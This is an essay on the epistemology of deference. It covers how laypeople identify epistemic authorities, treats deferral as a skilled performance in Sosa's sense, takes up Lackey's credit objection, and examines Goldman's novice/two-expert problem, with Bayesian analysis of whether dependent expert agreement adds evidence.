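# Expert Identification and Epistemic Trespassing as Failures of Skilled Deference

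## Deference, epistemic authority and recognised expertise

In epistemology, deference is believing a claim because someone better placed to know whether it is true believes or states it. People do this constantly, since no one has the time or training to check most of what they believe about medicine, law or the climate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the difficulty of deferring well to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

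Alvin Goldman's paper shaped much of the later work on how a layperson can choose between experts. A separate literature concerns epistemic trespassing, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence or skills, as experts from other fields sometimes do. More recently, *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics* (Kallestrup and Cavasin, 2025) treats deferring as something a person can be good or bad at. It builds on Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge, in which to know something is to reach the truth through one's own competence.

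### What deferring is

A patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks her doctor whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. He tells her not to combine them, and she believes him. She knows no pharmacology and holds the belief because he does. She is the deferrer and he is the deferee on the question of whether the two drugs are safe together.

On Kallestrup and Cavasin's account, the patient gains knowledge in this way only if she holds her belief because the doctor holds it, and he holds it because of what he knows about drugs. They imagine a leading historian of science who correctly believes that Einstein wrote "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies", but only because Einstein was the first famous physicist who came to mind. A layperson who defers to the historian gets a true belief but not knowledge, because the historian's expertise played no part in the answer.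 The deferrer must also know who the deferee is well enough not to confuse one authority with another. The two need not have spoken, as long as the deferrer has learned what the deferee thinks.

Kallestrup and Cavasin stipulate that the deferee is always better placed than the person who defers. Taken strictly, this means that a patient who believes a quack has tried to defer and failed. Ordinary speech is looser, and it does no harm to say that she deferred badly.

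Much of what people learn from one another involves no such gap in competence. A colleague who says that the lift is broken knows this only from walking past it, and anyone else who had walked past would know it too. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, allows for authority even over a single fact like this, such as the time of day or the weather where the speaker is. Kallestrup and Cavasin tie authority to a subject matter, so on their view the colleague is an ordinary informant. Two virologists comparing notes on a virus are a different case, because both know the subject and each has a considered view to compare with the other's.

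Obedience concerns what a person does, so a patient could avoid ibuprofen to please her doctor while thinking his warning nonsense. Jäger reports the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's observation that one can obey a command without trusting that it commands the right thing, but cannot believe an authority without trusting that person for the truth. The same person often has both the authority to command and authority over belief. A fire chief, for example, gives orders and holds her post because of what she knows about fires. Philosophers disagree about how similar the two kinds of authority are. In *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014), McMyler argues that most epistemologists tacitly reject any authority over belief that closely resembles the authority to command, and that we should accept both or reject both unless someone can show a relevant difference.

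Deferring also differs from being persuaded. Suppose the doctor explains that ibuprofen makes the kidneys hold on to salt and water, which raises blood pressure. If the patient can assess the premises and see that they support the conclusion, she has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, and she no longer needs the doctor's word. If she cannot assess them, but infers from the way he argues that he knows his subject, her justification is indirect, and she is still relying on him. Most consultations fall somewhere between, as when the patient follows the reasoning but takes the claim about kidneys on trust.

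Philosophers disagree about how much of her own judgement a layperson should then set aside. Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief replaces the layperson's own reasons rather than being added to them. Jäger sets out and criticises the argument for this view, which rests on track records. If the doctor is right more often than the patient, she does best by matching his record, and each time she lets her own reasoning overrule him, she pulls her record back towards what it would be without him. But authorities are not omniscient, and the patient may remember a bad reaction to a similar drug that appears nowhere in her notes. An authority may also give an answer that no one should accept. Jäger repeats Zagzebski's own example of a previously sensible doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, finds the case for wholesale replacement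 stronger where the layperson is outright incompetent to assess the evidence, as most people are with raw climate data. Kallestrup and Cavasin think a layperson should consider all her evidence and give the authority's word a great deal of weight.

### Epistemic authority

According to Kallestrup and Cavasin, one person is an epistemic authority for another on a subject if and only if the first is epistemically superior to the second on that subject. Being superior means having more or better evidence and being skilled at evaluating it. The skill matters as much as the evidence, since a patient could have every published trial of ibuprofen and still be unable to judge what they show. Authority also depends on who is being compared and on what subject. A doctor who is an authority for his patient on drugs may not be one for a pharmacologist, and the patient may be an authority for the doctor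 on boilers.

Epistemic superiority alone does not make someone an authority. A toddler who knows next to nothing about a topic knows more than a younger toddler who knows nothing about it, but nobody would call the older child an authority. Kallestrup and Cavasin therefore add a minimum threshold, requiring an authority to have enough evidence and skill to acquire substantial knowledge of the subject. They do not specify how much knowledge is substantial, since this varies by subject. The threshold matters to the deferrer because she wants a true answer, and a source slightly less ignorant than herself is unlikely to supply one.

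Jäger also requires the gap in reliability to be large enough. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, the first is not normally an authority for the second. This requirement is independent of the threshold. Two senior cardiologists may both know enough to meet the threshold and still differ by only two points. The toddlers differ in reliability, but neither knows much.

Where the threshold is set matters in ordinary cases. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce describes a grandmother, Loren, who knows zoology only vaguely but well enough to explain to her grandson how fish breathe. Croce calls her an epistemic authority for the boy. He accepts that authority needs some minimum, but sets it low in his examples. Loren probably falls short of Kallestrup and Cavasin's standard of substantial knowledge. If so, the boy is not, strictly speaking, deferring to her, which is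 slightly awkward because he is quite right to believe her.

Their definition also makes authority a matter of fact. Jäger notes that some philosophers instead define an authority as anyone whom the other person believes to be better placed. That definition may help explain why people follow the leaders they do, but it is of little use for judging whether they chose well, because anyone they took for an authority would be one.

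### Recognised experts

Kallestrup and Cavasin use "expert" only for people with the social marks of expertise, such as a professional role or official credentials. "Recognised expert" is clearer, because many authors use "expert" for someone who actually knows the subject. Goldman, for instance, distinguishes objective experts from reputational ones, whom people widely believe to be experts whether or not they are. Jäger remarks that some writers use "expert" and "authority" interchangeably.

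Epistemic authority and recognised expertise can occur separately. Kallestrup and Cavasin give the example of a person with no credentials in aeronautical engineering who builds an aeroplane that flies. That person is an authority on the subject for most of us, even though no institution recognises them as one. Croce describes the reverse case, a closed community whose charismatic leader claims to heal the sick with spiritual powers. His followers consult him about illness, though he knows nothing about it. Emma, a young member who has read an introductory medical textbook, is a better source than he is, but no one there would consult her. Whether she is a good enough source to count as an authority again depends on where the threshold is set.

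Worsnip shows why the distinction matters for the common advice to defer to experts. If an expert is anyone with the public status of one, experts are easy to find, but some will be misinformed, biased or dishonest, so the advice is sometimes bad. The advice is much sounder if experts are people with a reliable record of being right, but it is then very hard to follow, since checking the record seems to require the knowledge that the layperson lacks. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. On this approach, the patient can see that her doctor is a recognised expert, and has to infer from this that he is the epistemic authority she needs.

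### Helping laypeople or advancing a field

Authors who use "expert" for people with real knowledge disagree about what such people must have, and Eder and Brössel report in *Experts* that no definition is widely accepted. In 2001 Goldman proposed that an expert has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skills to apply it successfully to new questions. He too set a minimum standard, so someone who avoids a few popular errors in a population full of them is not thereby an expert. In 2018 he defined an expert as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems in the field that they could not solve on their own. Croce quotes this later definition in order to reject it.

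Croce's first case against it is Denny, a ski instructor with an exceptional memory. Denny learns by heart the answers to all 10,000 questions from which a physiology examination draws 100, and feeds them to his brother, who passes with distinction. Denny has more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and he has certainly been of help. Yet he has no idea how the answers hang together. Croce concludes that an expert needs understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a field connect. (Goldman's 2001 definition copes with Denny better than the later one, since Denny could do nothing with a question that was not on the list.)

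Two further cases test whether the capacity to help laypeople makes someone an expert. Loren can help her grandson, and a beginner in Portuguese can help a friend who speaks none, but neither helper is an expert. Goldman might answer that they cannot help with "a variety of problems", but he does not say how much variety is enough. Shyler's case is harder for him to accommodate. She is a chemist who makes real discoveries, works alone whenever she can, and cannot explain anything to a novice. Croce argues that she is plainly an expert, so the capacity to help laypeople cannot be what makes her one.

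Croce instead holds that experts are people who can contribute to the progress of their field. This requires understanding the field better than most people do, and traits such as perseverance and creativity, which differ from the patience and sensitivity that make a good teacher. Shyler qualifies, but Loren and Denny do not. Eder and Brössel ask whether this would exclude most doctors, engineers and architects, who use science but don't typically add to it. Grundmann, in *Experts*, mentions wine connoisseurs, whose field is not a science, and mathematicians who have greatly advanced biology without being biologists.

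Grundmann's definition of an expert, like Kallestrup and Cavasin's definition of an authority, rests on evidence and skill, but he compares the expert with most people, while they compare the authority with one deferrer. He denies that expertise requires understanding. In his account, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan saw the solutions to hard problems without having proofs, and lay mathematicians should still have deferred to him. Eder and Brössel doubt this description because Ramanujan's insight seems to them a prime example of grasping a subject. Their objection does not affect Grundmann's point about deference, which depends only on how reliable Ramanujan was.

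The definition of an expert determines what a patient must look for. If experts are people who can help laypeople, she can look for evidence in the consulting room that the doctor grasps her question and that his answers solve her problems. By that test Shyler would do worse than a fluent teacher who knows far less. If experts are people who advance their field, she must look for discoveries and publications, which she can count but hardly judge, and she may pass over her own doctor for a laboratory scientist who has never treated anyone. Croce could reply that she needs an epistemic authority and not an expert in his sense, and for her purpose that seems right. Her doctor needs better evidence about drugs than she has, competence in weighing it, and an answer to her question, but he need not be a gifted teacher or have contributed to pharmacology. Kallestrup and Cavasin's definition picks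 out just those three requirements, so it suits deference better than either definition of an expert. It does not make the search easier, because a layperson is badly placed to assess another person's evidence and skill.

The first problem of skilled deference is how someone who knows that she needs an authority can find one. Goldman poses an especially hard version, asking how a layperson can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The second problem arises when people do not think they need an authority. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads and goes on to claim special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against the disruption of children's education. Worsnip classes this as trespassing in Ballantyne's sense. Kallestrup and Cavasin do not discuss such cases, but their terms readily apply. The epidemiologist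 is still a recognised expert when he turns to schooling, but nothing in his training makes him an authority on how to strike that balance. He has to notice that the question has changed and judge whether he should now defer to somebody else.

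## Deferring as a skilled performance

When the patient asks her doctor about ibuprofen, she is attempting to get a true answer from someone who has it. Ernest Sosa has a general theory of what makes attempts go well, whether a person is shooting an arrow, driving a car or forming a belief. He discusses deference but does not work it into the theory, and Kallestrup and Cavasin set out to do so.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

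An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if she shoots competently. A beginner can hit the target by luck, and a champion can miss because of a gust. A shot can be both accurate and adroit and still owe its success to luck. In a review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, published under the same title, Greco describes an arrow that one unexpected wind blows off course and another blows back. The archer shot well, but the arrow hit the target only because the second wind cancelled out the first. Sosa calls a shot apt when it hits the target because the archer shot competently.

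Sosa treats belief as an attempt at truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person forms it competently, and apt if it is true because she forms it competently. Apt belief is his most basic grade of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. The theory explains why some true and well-supported beliefs are not knowledge, a problem that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Suppose a walker sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there is one, hidden behind a rock. Her eyesight is good and her belief is true, but her eyesight is not why the belief is true, just as the archer's aim is not why the arrow hit the target.

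Sosa judges an attempt only by its own aim. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (Marshall, 2016), he says that a hunter's shot can be outstanding as a shot even if it is a horrible murder. By the same standard, pleasing her doctor or ending up with a sore knee does not affect how good the patient's deferral is as a deferral.

### Skill, shape and situation

In Sosa's view, a complete competence consists of skill, shape and situation. Kallestrup and Cavasin illustrate this with a driver. Her skill is her basic ability to drive, which she keeps while asleep. Her shape is her temporary condition, such as being awake, sober and alert. Her situation includes sitting at the wheel of a reliable vehicle on a dry road. Skill is fairly stable, but shape and situation can change within minutes. A good driver who has been drinking is in bad shape, and a sober one on black ice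 is in a bad situation, but both still know how to drive.

A success is apt when the skill produces it, in a shape and situation that allow the skill to work. Kallestrup and Cavasin do not treat the complete competence as the cause, because having one just means that a person would very likely succeed if she tried.

Competences vary in breadth as well as reliability. Sosa remarked to Marshall that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would rarely miss, but her competence would be unimpressive. Likewise, a patient who consulted only her family doctor, and only about common illnesses, would rarely defer badly, but she wouldn't know whom to ask when her boiler failed or she needed a will. Competence also includes knowing when not to try. Sosa regards suspending judgement as holding back from an attempt, as a hunter does when the light is poor. If a patient can't find anyone likely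 to know the answer, the competent response may be to leave the question open.

### When a deferral succeeds

An archer succeeds if the arrow hits the target, however it gets there. Kallestrup and Cavasin ask more of a deferral. It succeeds only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The deferrer forms a true belief that answers her question.
- She holds the belief because the deferee holds or states it.
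- She correctly identifies the deferee.
- The deferee gives the answer because of a competence superior to hers.

The last condition rules out the historian of science who correctly named Einstein without drawing on his expertise. The layperson who asked him still chose well, because he would have been a good source on most other questions in his field, and she could hardly have discovered that he wasn't using his expertise without asking how he knew. A person can therefore defer competently and form a true belief, yet fail to gain knowledge through no fault of her own.

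The requirement to identify the deferee is harder to assess. Kallestrup and Cavasin imagine a layperson who attributes a belief to one authority while confusing her with another. They say that even if the first authority does hold that belief, the layperson does not gain knowledge by deferring to her. Suppose the patient remembers an article warning against ibuprofen and thinks that her doctor wrote it, when another doctor did. Her doctor agrees with the warning, but his agreement played no part in forming her belief. If he had disagreed, she would still have believed the warning and wrongly thought that he supported it.

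But the doctor who actually wrote the article presumably knew the subject, so her belief still comes from somebody's competence. It seems harsh to deny that she knows when she is mistaken only about the author's name. Kallestrup and Cavasin require a "reasonably good grasp" of who the deferee is. A patient who calls a locum by the wrong name can still pick out the person advising her, so on a generous reading she meets this condition. Confusing two authorities does more harm when they disagree, or when only one of them knows about the question.

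### When a deferral is apt

A deferral is apt if it succeeds because of the deferrer's own competence. Kallestrup and Cavasin say this is a competence at identifying a relevant deferee, meaning an authority on the subject who can reliably give a true answer to the deferrer's question. The deferrer usually exercises it by knowing which professional roles and qualifications go with which subjects.

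The patient meets every condition. She comes to believe, truly, that she should not take ibuprofen with her tablets. She believes it because her doctor says so, and she knows who he is. He says so because he knows what ibuprofen does to blood pressure. Her deferral therefore succeeds. It is also apt, because she got his answer by knowing whom to ask. Her neighbour recommends ibuprofen for everything, but she took the question to someone with medical training. She was alert enough to follow what he told her, and the practice she went to employs real doctors. (Kallestrup and Cavasin also describe two higher grades: a deferral is fully apt if she is rightly aware that it is apt, and secure if her competence could not easily have been missing.)

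Changing one element of the case at a time shows how each can fail.

| What changes | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The truth of the answer | The doctor mixes up two drugs and tells her that ibuprofen is safe. | The deferral fails because her belief is false. |
| The basis of her belief | She ignores the doctor but believes the same thing because of a horoscope. | It fails because her belief does not rest on his word. |
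| Her grasp of who the deferee is | She credits her doctor with another doctor's article. | It fails on a strict reading. |
| The source of the answer | The doctor is not listening and says "no" out of habit. | It fails because his knowledge played no part. |
| Her skill | She would believe anyone about drugs, and asks a stranger on a bus who happens to be a pharmacologist. | It succeeds but is not apt. |
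| Her shape | She is feverish, mistakes another patient for a doctor and believes his lucky guess. | It fails because he is not an authority. |
| Her situation | An impostor with convincing certificates is running the practice, and guesses correctly. | It fails because he is not an authority. |

The patient's belief is true in every case but the first, so we can tell little about how well someone deferred from whether her belief is true. A failed deferral doesn't show that she lacks skill either. When the doctor slips up, stops listening or turns out to be an impostor, the patient has done what a competent patient would do. When she has a fever, she still has the skill but is in no condition to use it. She lacks the skill only in the meeting on the bus, where the deferral succeeds.

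A competent deferral can also succeed by luck, like the arrow that one wind blows off course and a second blows back. Suppose the patient chooses a specialist carefully and trusts the clinic to book her in with the right person. A booking error moves her to an unqualified man's list, and a second error moves her to another real specialist, who answers her correctly. Her deferral is adroit because she chose competently, and successful because she got a true answer from an authority. It is not apt, because she reached that authority through the second error rather than through her competence.

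### Whether the deferrer earns any credit

Even when the patient's deferral is apt, the doctor supplies all the pharmacological knowledge. On Sosa's theory, the patient's belief is knowledge only if she deserves credit for its being true, and she seems to have done little to deserve it. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, raises this problem for every theory on which knowers deserve credit for the truth of what they know. In her main example, Morris arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who has lived in the city all her life, tells him that it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Lackey thinks that Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but that the passer-by deserves the credit for his being right.

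Defenders of these theories use credit to separate knowledge from lucky true belief. Lackey argues that no standard of credit can do this and still allow Morris to know. She compares him with Fiona, who sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts that she could not have told from real ones. Many philosophers deny that Fiona knows it is a barn. Yet her eyesight does far more to explain her true belief than Morris's choice of passer-by does to explain his, so any standard low enough to give Morris credit will give it to Fiona too. Sosa accepts that Fiona has animal knowledge, which Lackey considers an unwelcome concession.

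Wayne Riggs, one of the philosophers Lackey is answering, denies that Morris knows where the tower is, because believing a random stranger without reflection is terrible practice. Lackey replies that Morris is not that gullible. He would not have believed someone who was obviously drunk or who told him that the tower was in France. John Greco had argued earlier that Morris earns credit because he can tell good testimony from bad. Lackey objects that being able to tell drunk strangers from sober ones does not explain why Morris is right that the tower is two blocks away. If Greco means the ability to tell honest, well-informed strangers from the rest, she argues, hardly anyone has it, and we would have to give up much of what we ordinarily take ourselves to know, such as the name of the woman in the next seat on a plane.

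Sosa replies that credit can be shared, as when a receiver in American football shares the credit for a touchdown with the quarterback and the linemen. In his interview with Marshall, he limits this reply with the example of an expert archer guiding a beginner's hands. If the beginner decides only when to let go, he is partly responsible for there being a shot but not for its hitting the target. Likewise, a listener must contribute to the truth of her belief as well as to her having it. Sosa thinks this contribution can be as slight as listening carefully enough not to misunderstand.

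Lackey doubts that Morris does even his share. She compares him to a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team or the crowd, but has no idea whether the player who catches the ball is well placed. She also argues that partial credit is not enough for knowledge. In her example, Isabella spends days on a long mathematical proof. Her roommate removes a negation sign one night and adds one elsewhere the next, and the two changes happen to cancel out. Isabella deserves much of the credit for reaching a true conclusion, but she does not know that it is true.

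The objection has less force against careful deferral than against asking a stranger the way. Lackey herself allows that someone who researches a doctor's background and chooses her for her outstanding credentials may deserve some credit for the resulting belief. That person uses the competence on which Kallestrup and Cavasin base apt deferral. They could say that the passer-by is an authority on the streets of Chicago, and that Morris's deferral to her succeeds but is not apt. He might still know where the tower is, in the same ordinary way that people know a lift is broken because a colleague told them.

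Most patients register with the nearest practice and never look into the doctor's record, which puts them somewhere between Morris and the careful researcher. Lackey observes that if Morris had asked someone who confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, he would have formed a false belief without being any different himself. The patient would likewise have formed a false belief with a worse doctor. But with the same doctor and less skill of her own, she might have believed her neighbour instead. So although the doctor's competence explains why his answer is true, she has contributed to the truth of her belief, as Sosa requires, because her own competence led her to believe him rather than the neighbour.

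Kallestrup and Cavasin are less clear about how to divide the credit. They write that the truth of the belief is "very much down to the deferee", but also that the success of an apt deferral is "mostly due to the deferrer's competence". A patient can deserve most of the credit for finding the doctor, even if the doctor deserves most of the credit for the answer. But Kallestrup and Cavasin define success to include both, so "mostly" overstates the patient's share. As Greco reports it, Sosa requires only that a success come "sufficiently through competence".

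Isabella's case shows that a share of the credit is not enough if the rest is due to chance. Her conclusion is true partly because two pranks happened to cancel out, whereas the patient's belief is true because her own competence led her to a competent doctor. I think this reply is adequate for deferral, but it changes the theory, because the size of the deferrer's share now matters less than whether competence, hers or someone else's, explains every step by which she reached the truth.

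### Skill or virtue

Horst, in *Is Epistemic Competence a Skill?*, accepts that we should evaluate beliefs by the competences behind them, but denies that those competences are skills like archery. People can choose not to use a skill. A chess player may see the winning move and not make it because her opponent is a sore loser, and that doesn't make her a worse player. Virtues such as kindness are different, because a kind person who sees somebody in urgent need of help will give it unless something more important prevents her. If someone walks past without such a reason, we doubt that she is kind.

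Horst argues that competence in forming beliefs resembles kindness in this respect. On election night in 2016, someone who expected Hillary Clinton to win sees results that make Donald Trump's victory clear. She cannot put off believing it until morning to enjoy one last peaceful night, and if she could, it would count against her as a believer. A basketball player can accept a large sum to attempt a foolish shot from the far end of the court, but a similar offer cannot make anyone believe something against strong evidence.

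Sosa gives the will a larger role. He told Marshall that a considered belief is a standing policy of answering yes to a question, much like a driver's policy of stopping at yellow lights. The comparison does not resolve the election case, because a driver can go through a yellow light to win a bet but cannot stop believing a clear election result for the same reason.

Matt Stichter, who defends the comparison between virtue and skill, points out that nobody acquires or keeps a skill without strong motivation to practise. Horst replies that this motivation lasts only as long as the person wants to keep the skill. Stichter also notes that we judge skilled people by their commitment as well as their ability. Horst agrees but says someone can have the ability without the commitment, citing the footballer Diego Maradona.

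A more promising reply is that we choose whether to look into a question, just as we choose whether to play chess. Horst grants this but says we do not choose how to respond to the evidence once we have it. If a person gives up an inquiry and then happens to find sufficient evidence, she will normally believe what it supports.

Horst does not discuss deference, but his distinction applies to its two stages in different ways. A person can choose whether to seek out an authority. The patient may be too busy to ask her doctor, or may ask her neighbour out of politeness, and still know who has the answer. Accepting the authority's answer is less optional. Once she recognises that the doctor knows about drugs and hears his warning, she has strong evidence against combining them. If her knee pain leads her to keep believing that ibuprofen is safe, she is responding badly to that evidence. On Kallestrup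 and Cavasin's account, her deferral also fails, because she does not form the true belief he offers.

Their conditions therefore survive the objection, provided that "skill" covers both finding the right person and responding properly to what they say. But the objection shows that the ability to find an authority differs from the willingness to look for one. A patient who knows whom to ask but never gets round to it has the skill and lacks conscientiousness. Some virtue epistemologists, including Linda Zagzebski, count character traits such as conscientiousness and humility among the intellectual virtues. Sosa and Horst give such traits only a supporting role, arguing that even narrow-minded people know things.

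## How a layperson can identify an expert

The patient took her question about ibuprofen to a doctor because she knew that doctors study drugs. That is a modest thing to know, but an old argument implies that nobody in her position could find the right person except by luck:

1. A person without authority on a subject cannot reliably identify the people who have it.
2. A person with authority on the subject does not need to identify them.
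3. Everyone either has authority on the subject or lacks it.
4. Therefore, no one who needs an authority can reliably identify one.

Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, describes the usual argument that laypeople can't identify experts. Experts are the people who produce good arguments in their field, so anyone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones there can't tell who the experts are.

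Kallestrup and Cavasin answer that the first premise is false, because people who know nothing about a subject can use formal credentials as a proxy for authority. The patient can recognise a medical licence without knowing any pharmacology. The body that grants the licence is a kind of meta-expert, meaning an expert on who the experts are. In a community that functions normally, most recognised experts are epistemic authorities, so someone who consults only people with the right credentials will usually reach one. She will miss many authorities who have no credentials, but this matters little because she needs only one good source.

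Knowing who understands drugs is different from understanding drugs, and much easier. But the patient can't assess a medical council any better than she can assess a doctor, so she needs some reason to trust the council. Kallestrup and Cavasin assume in their reply that the certifying bodies do their job, but in some communities they don't. Credentials also help little when two people with the same credentials contradict each other.

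### Two experts who disagree

Suppose a second doctor tells the patient that a few days of ibuprofen would be safe, while the first insists that it would not. Both have a licence and twenty years of practice. This is Goldman's novice/two-expert problem, and the patient has to solve it without becoming an expert herself. A pharmacologist could compare each doctor's advice with her own views about the drug, but the patient has no such views, or none that she trusts.

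Goldman compares a patient whose two doctors disagree to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, but Goldman replies that even if the patient lacks the first doctor's reasons, she may have reasons to think they are better than the second doctor's.

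He divides experts' statements into two kinds. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and a layperson cannot check them because she either does not understand them or cannot tell whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to check them. The patient cannot check the esoteric statement that ibuprofen makes the kidneys retain salt, but she can read the leaflet in the packet to check the exoteric statement that it warns people with high blood pressure.

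Goldman lists five sources of evidence about which expert to trust: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by meta-experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Listening to the arguments

Most of the evidence an expert offers for a conclusion is esoteric, and so is how well that evidence supports it. A patient choosing between two doctors who disagree can therefore seldom judge their arguments directly, but she can watch how they argue. Suppose the first doctor has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the second cites, while the second never rebuts the first. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, and it can give the patient indirect justification for believing the first doctor.

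It can also mislead her, because she cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good. A speaker willing to make things up will always have an answer, while a careful expert sometimes has to say she doesn't know. Goldman gives even less weight to speed and fluency, which lawyers can coach witnesses to display. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. The patient can judge better when the argument touches something exoteric. If the second doctor denies that the leaflet contains a warning, and it does, she can see he is wrong without knowing any pharmacology.

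Laypeople often cannot watch experts debate each other, because experts defend their views at conferences and in journals, and the public gets the conclusions from short newspaper reports.

### Credentials and appraisals

The patient could instead ask what other experts think of the two doctors. A hospital consultant might tell her that one knows much more about blood pressure. Credentials provide the same sort of evidence in a more permanent form. Goldman assumes that examiners pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential therefore shows that established members of the field agreed with its holder on the fundamentals.

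Agreement among experts about who is qualified is only as reliable as their field. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had far less expertise than their qualifications suggested. Nguyen gives the example of Scientology, which selects and licenses its own experts. Even in a sound field, credentials may not help with a particular dispute. Two doctors who both passed their examinations may disagree about something the examinations didn't cover.

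### Counting heads

If most other doctors side with the first one, the patient seems to have a good reason to believe him. American courts applied a similar idea to scientific testimony. From 1923 to 1993, Goldman recounts, the testimony's underlying principle or method had to have gained "general acceptance" in the relevant field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, which included peer review.

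Goldman uses Bayesian probability to assess how strongly agreement among experts supports a claim. The strength of an endorsement depends on how much more likely the expert is to give it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. The endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent expert multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the claim initially had only a 1% chance of being true, the same two endorsements would raise that to about 14%.

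The second expert's contribution depends on how likely she was to agree with the first:

odds after both = odds before × (chance that the first affirms if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that the second then agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower would agree with him whether the claim was true or false, so the last fraction is 1 ÷ 1 and her agreement does not change the odds. If she agrees with him only 60% of the time, whether he is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people tells us no more than hearing it from one if all four are uncritically repeating the same source.

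The table shows the odds after two endorsements, starting from even odds, for different kinds of second expert.

| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Odds after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 to 1 |
| Copies the first and corrects half of the first's mistakes | 1 | 0.5 | 8 to 1 |
| Agrees 60% of the time, whatever the truth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 to 1 |
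| Always agrees | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

Independent experts will still often agree because they are good at finding the truth. If two experts each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and neither influences the other, they will give the same answer 68% of the time, so frequent agreement is not in itself a sign of copying. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett therefore counts two people's beliefs as completely independent if, whether we suppose the claim is true or suppose it is false, learning that one person holds their belief does not change the probability that the other holds theirs.

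When experts disagree, the larger side can have the weaker case. Suppose a layperson starts with even odds on a claim, and each expert who affirms it multiplies the odds by 4, while each who denies it divides them by 4. If three experts affirm the claim and two deny it, all judging independently, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour. If two of the three who affirm it are merely repeating the third, the odds become 4 to 1 against. A more reliable expert should also count for more. The affirmation of an expert who affirms true claims with probability 0.95 and false ones with probability 0.05 multiplies the odds by 19, whereas two of the ordinary experts together multiply them by 16.

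Goldman therefore concludes that counting experts is useful when almost all of them agree, but seldom when the numbers are close, because a layperson rarely knows enough about each side's reliability and independence. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to follow them, because he thinks creationists rely more heavily on a few opinion leaders.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can provide additional evidence. She may have reached her view independently, for example through a different experiment. Or she may have heard the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws he had not considered, and found none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume that they do not. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field very often share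 influences, and laypeople have good reason to believe that they do.

### Whether followers add anything

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's treatment of followers is not true in general. He objects that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples unconvincing. A follower might matter because of how she came to follow that person. If ten people each carefully investigated several doctors and all chose the same one, their choice is evidence that the doctor is good, even if they now repeat everything she tells them.

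Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point in her own criticism of Goldman. Barnett illustrates it with a student who cheats in a logic exam and sees that Anna has given one answer, while Beth and Chad have given another. All three are good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer can still count, depending on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was reliable before trusting her, his agreement gives the student some reason to prefer Beth's answer to Anna's.

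Lackey accepts that Chad's answer adds nothing if he copied it blindly, but she explains this without a separate principle about dependence. In her view, someone who would copy any answer, however absurd, is not thinking rationally, so he is not Beth's equal as a judge of the question.

Barnett thinks we do need one, and constructs a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by its strut, which is also 90% reliable. They have never met Dawn or copied one another, and no one ever misapplies either method. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because millions of people applying the same method without error provide no more evidence than one person applying it.

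In Barnett's view, how much a second person's agreement adds depends on whether we could have predicted it. One person's belief is completely dependent on another's if knowing the second person's opinion would let us be certain of the first person's before we learned it. This also explains Lackey's case of careful copying. If the student does not know what Chad thinks of Beth, she learns that he trusts Beth when she sees him copy Beth's answer. If she already knows that he has looked into Beth's reliability and decided to copy her, she learns nothing more from seeing him do it. Similarly, the patient learns something from the research that ten people did when choosing a doctor, but nothing more from hearing each of them repeat the doctor's opinion of ibuprofen.

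A reliable opinion can also add nothing new. Barnett describes someone who asks three reliable friends, each working alone, and adopts the majority's answer. This person may well be right more often than any of the three, so a patient who could consult only one of the four should choose her. But if the patient has already heard from all three friends, asking her adds no information.

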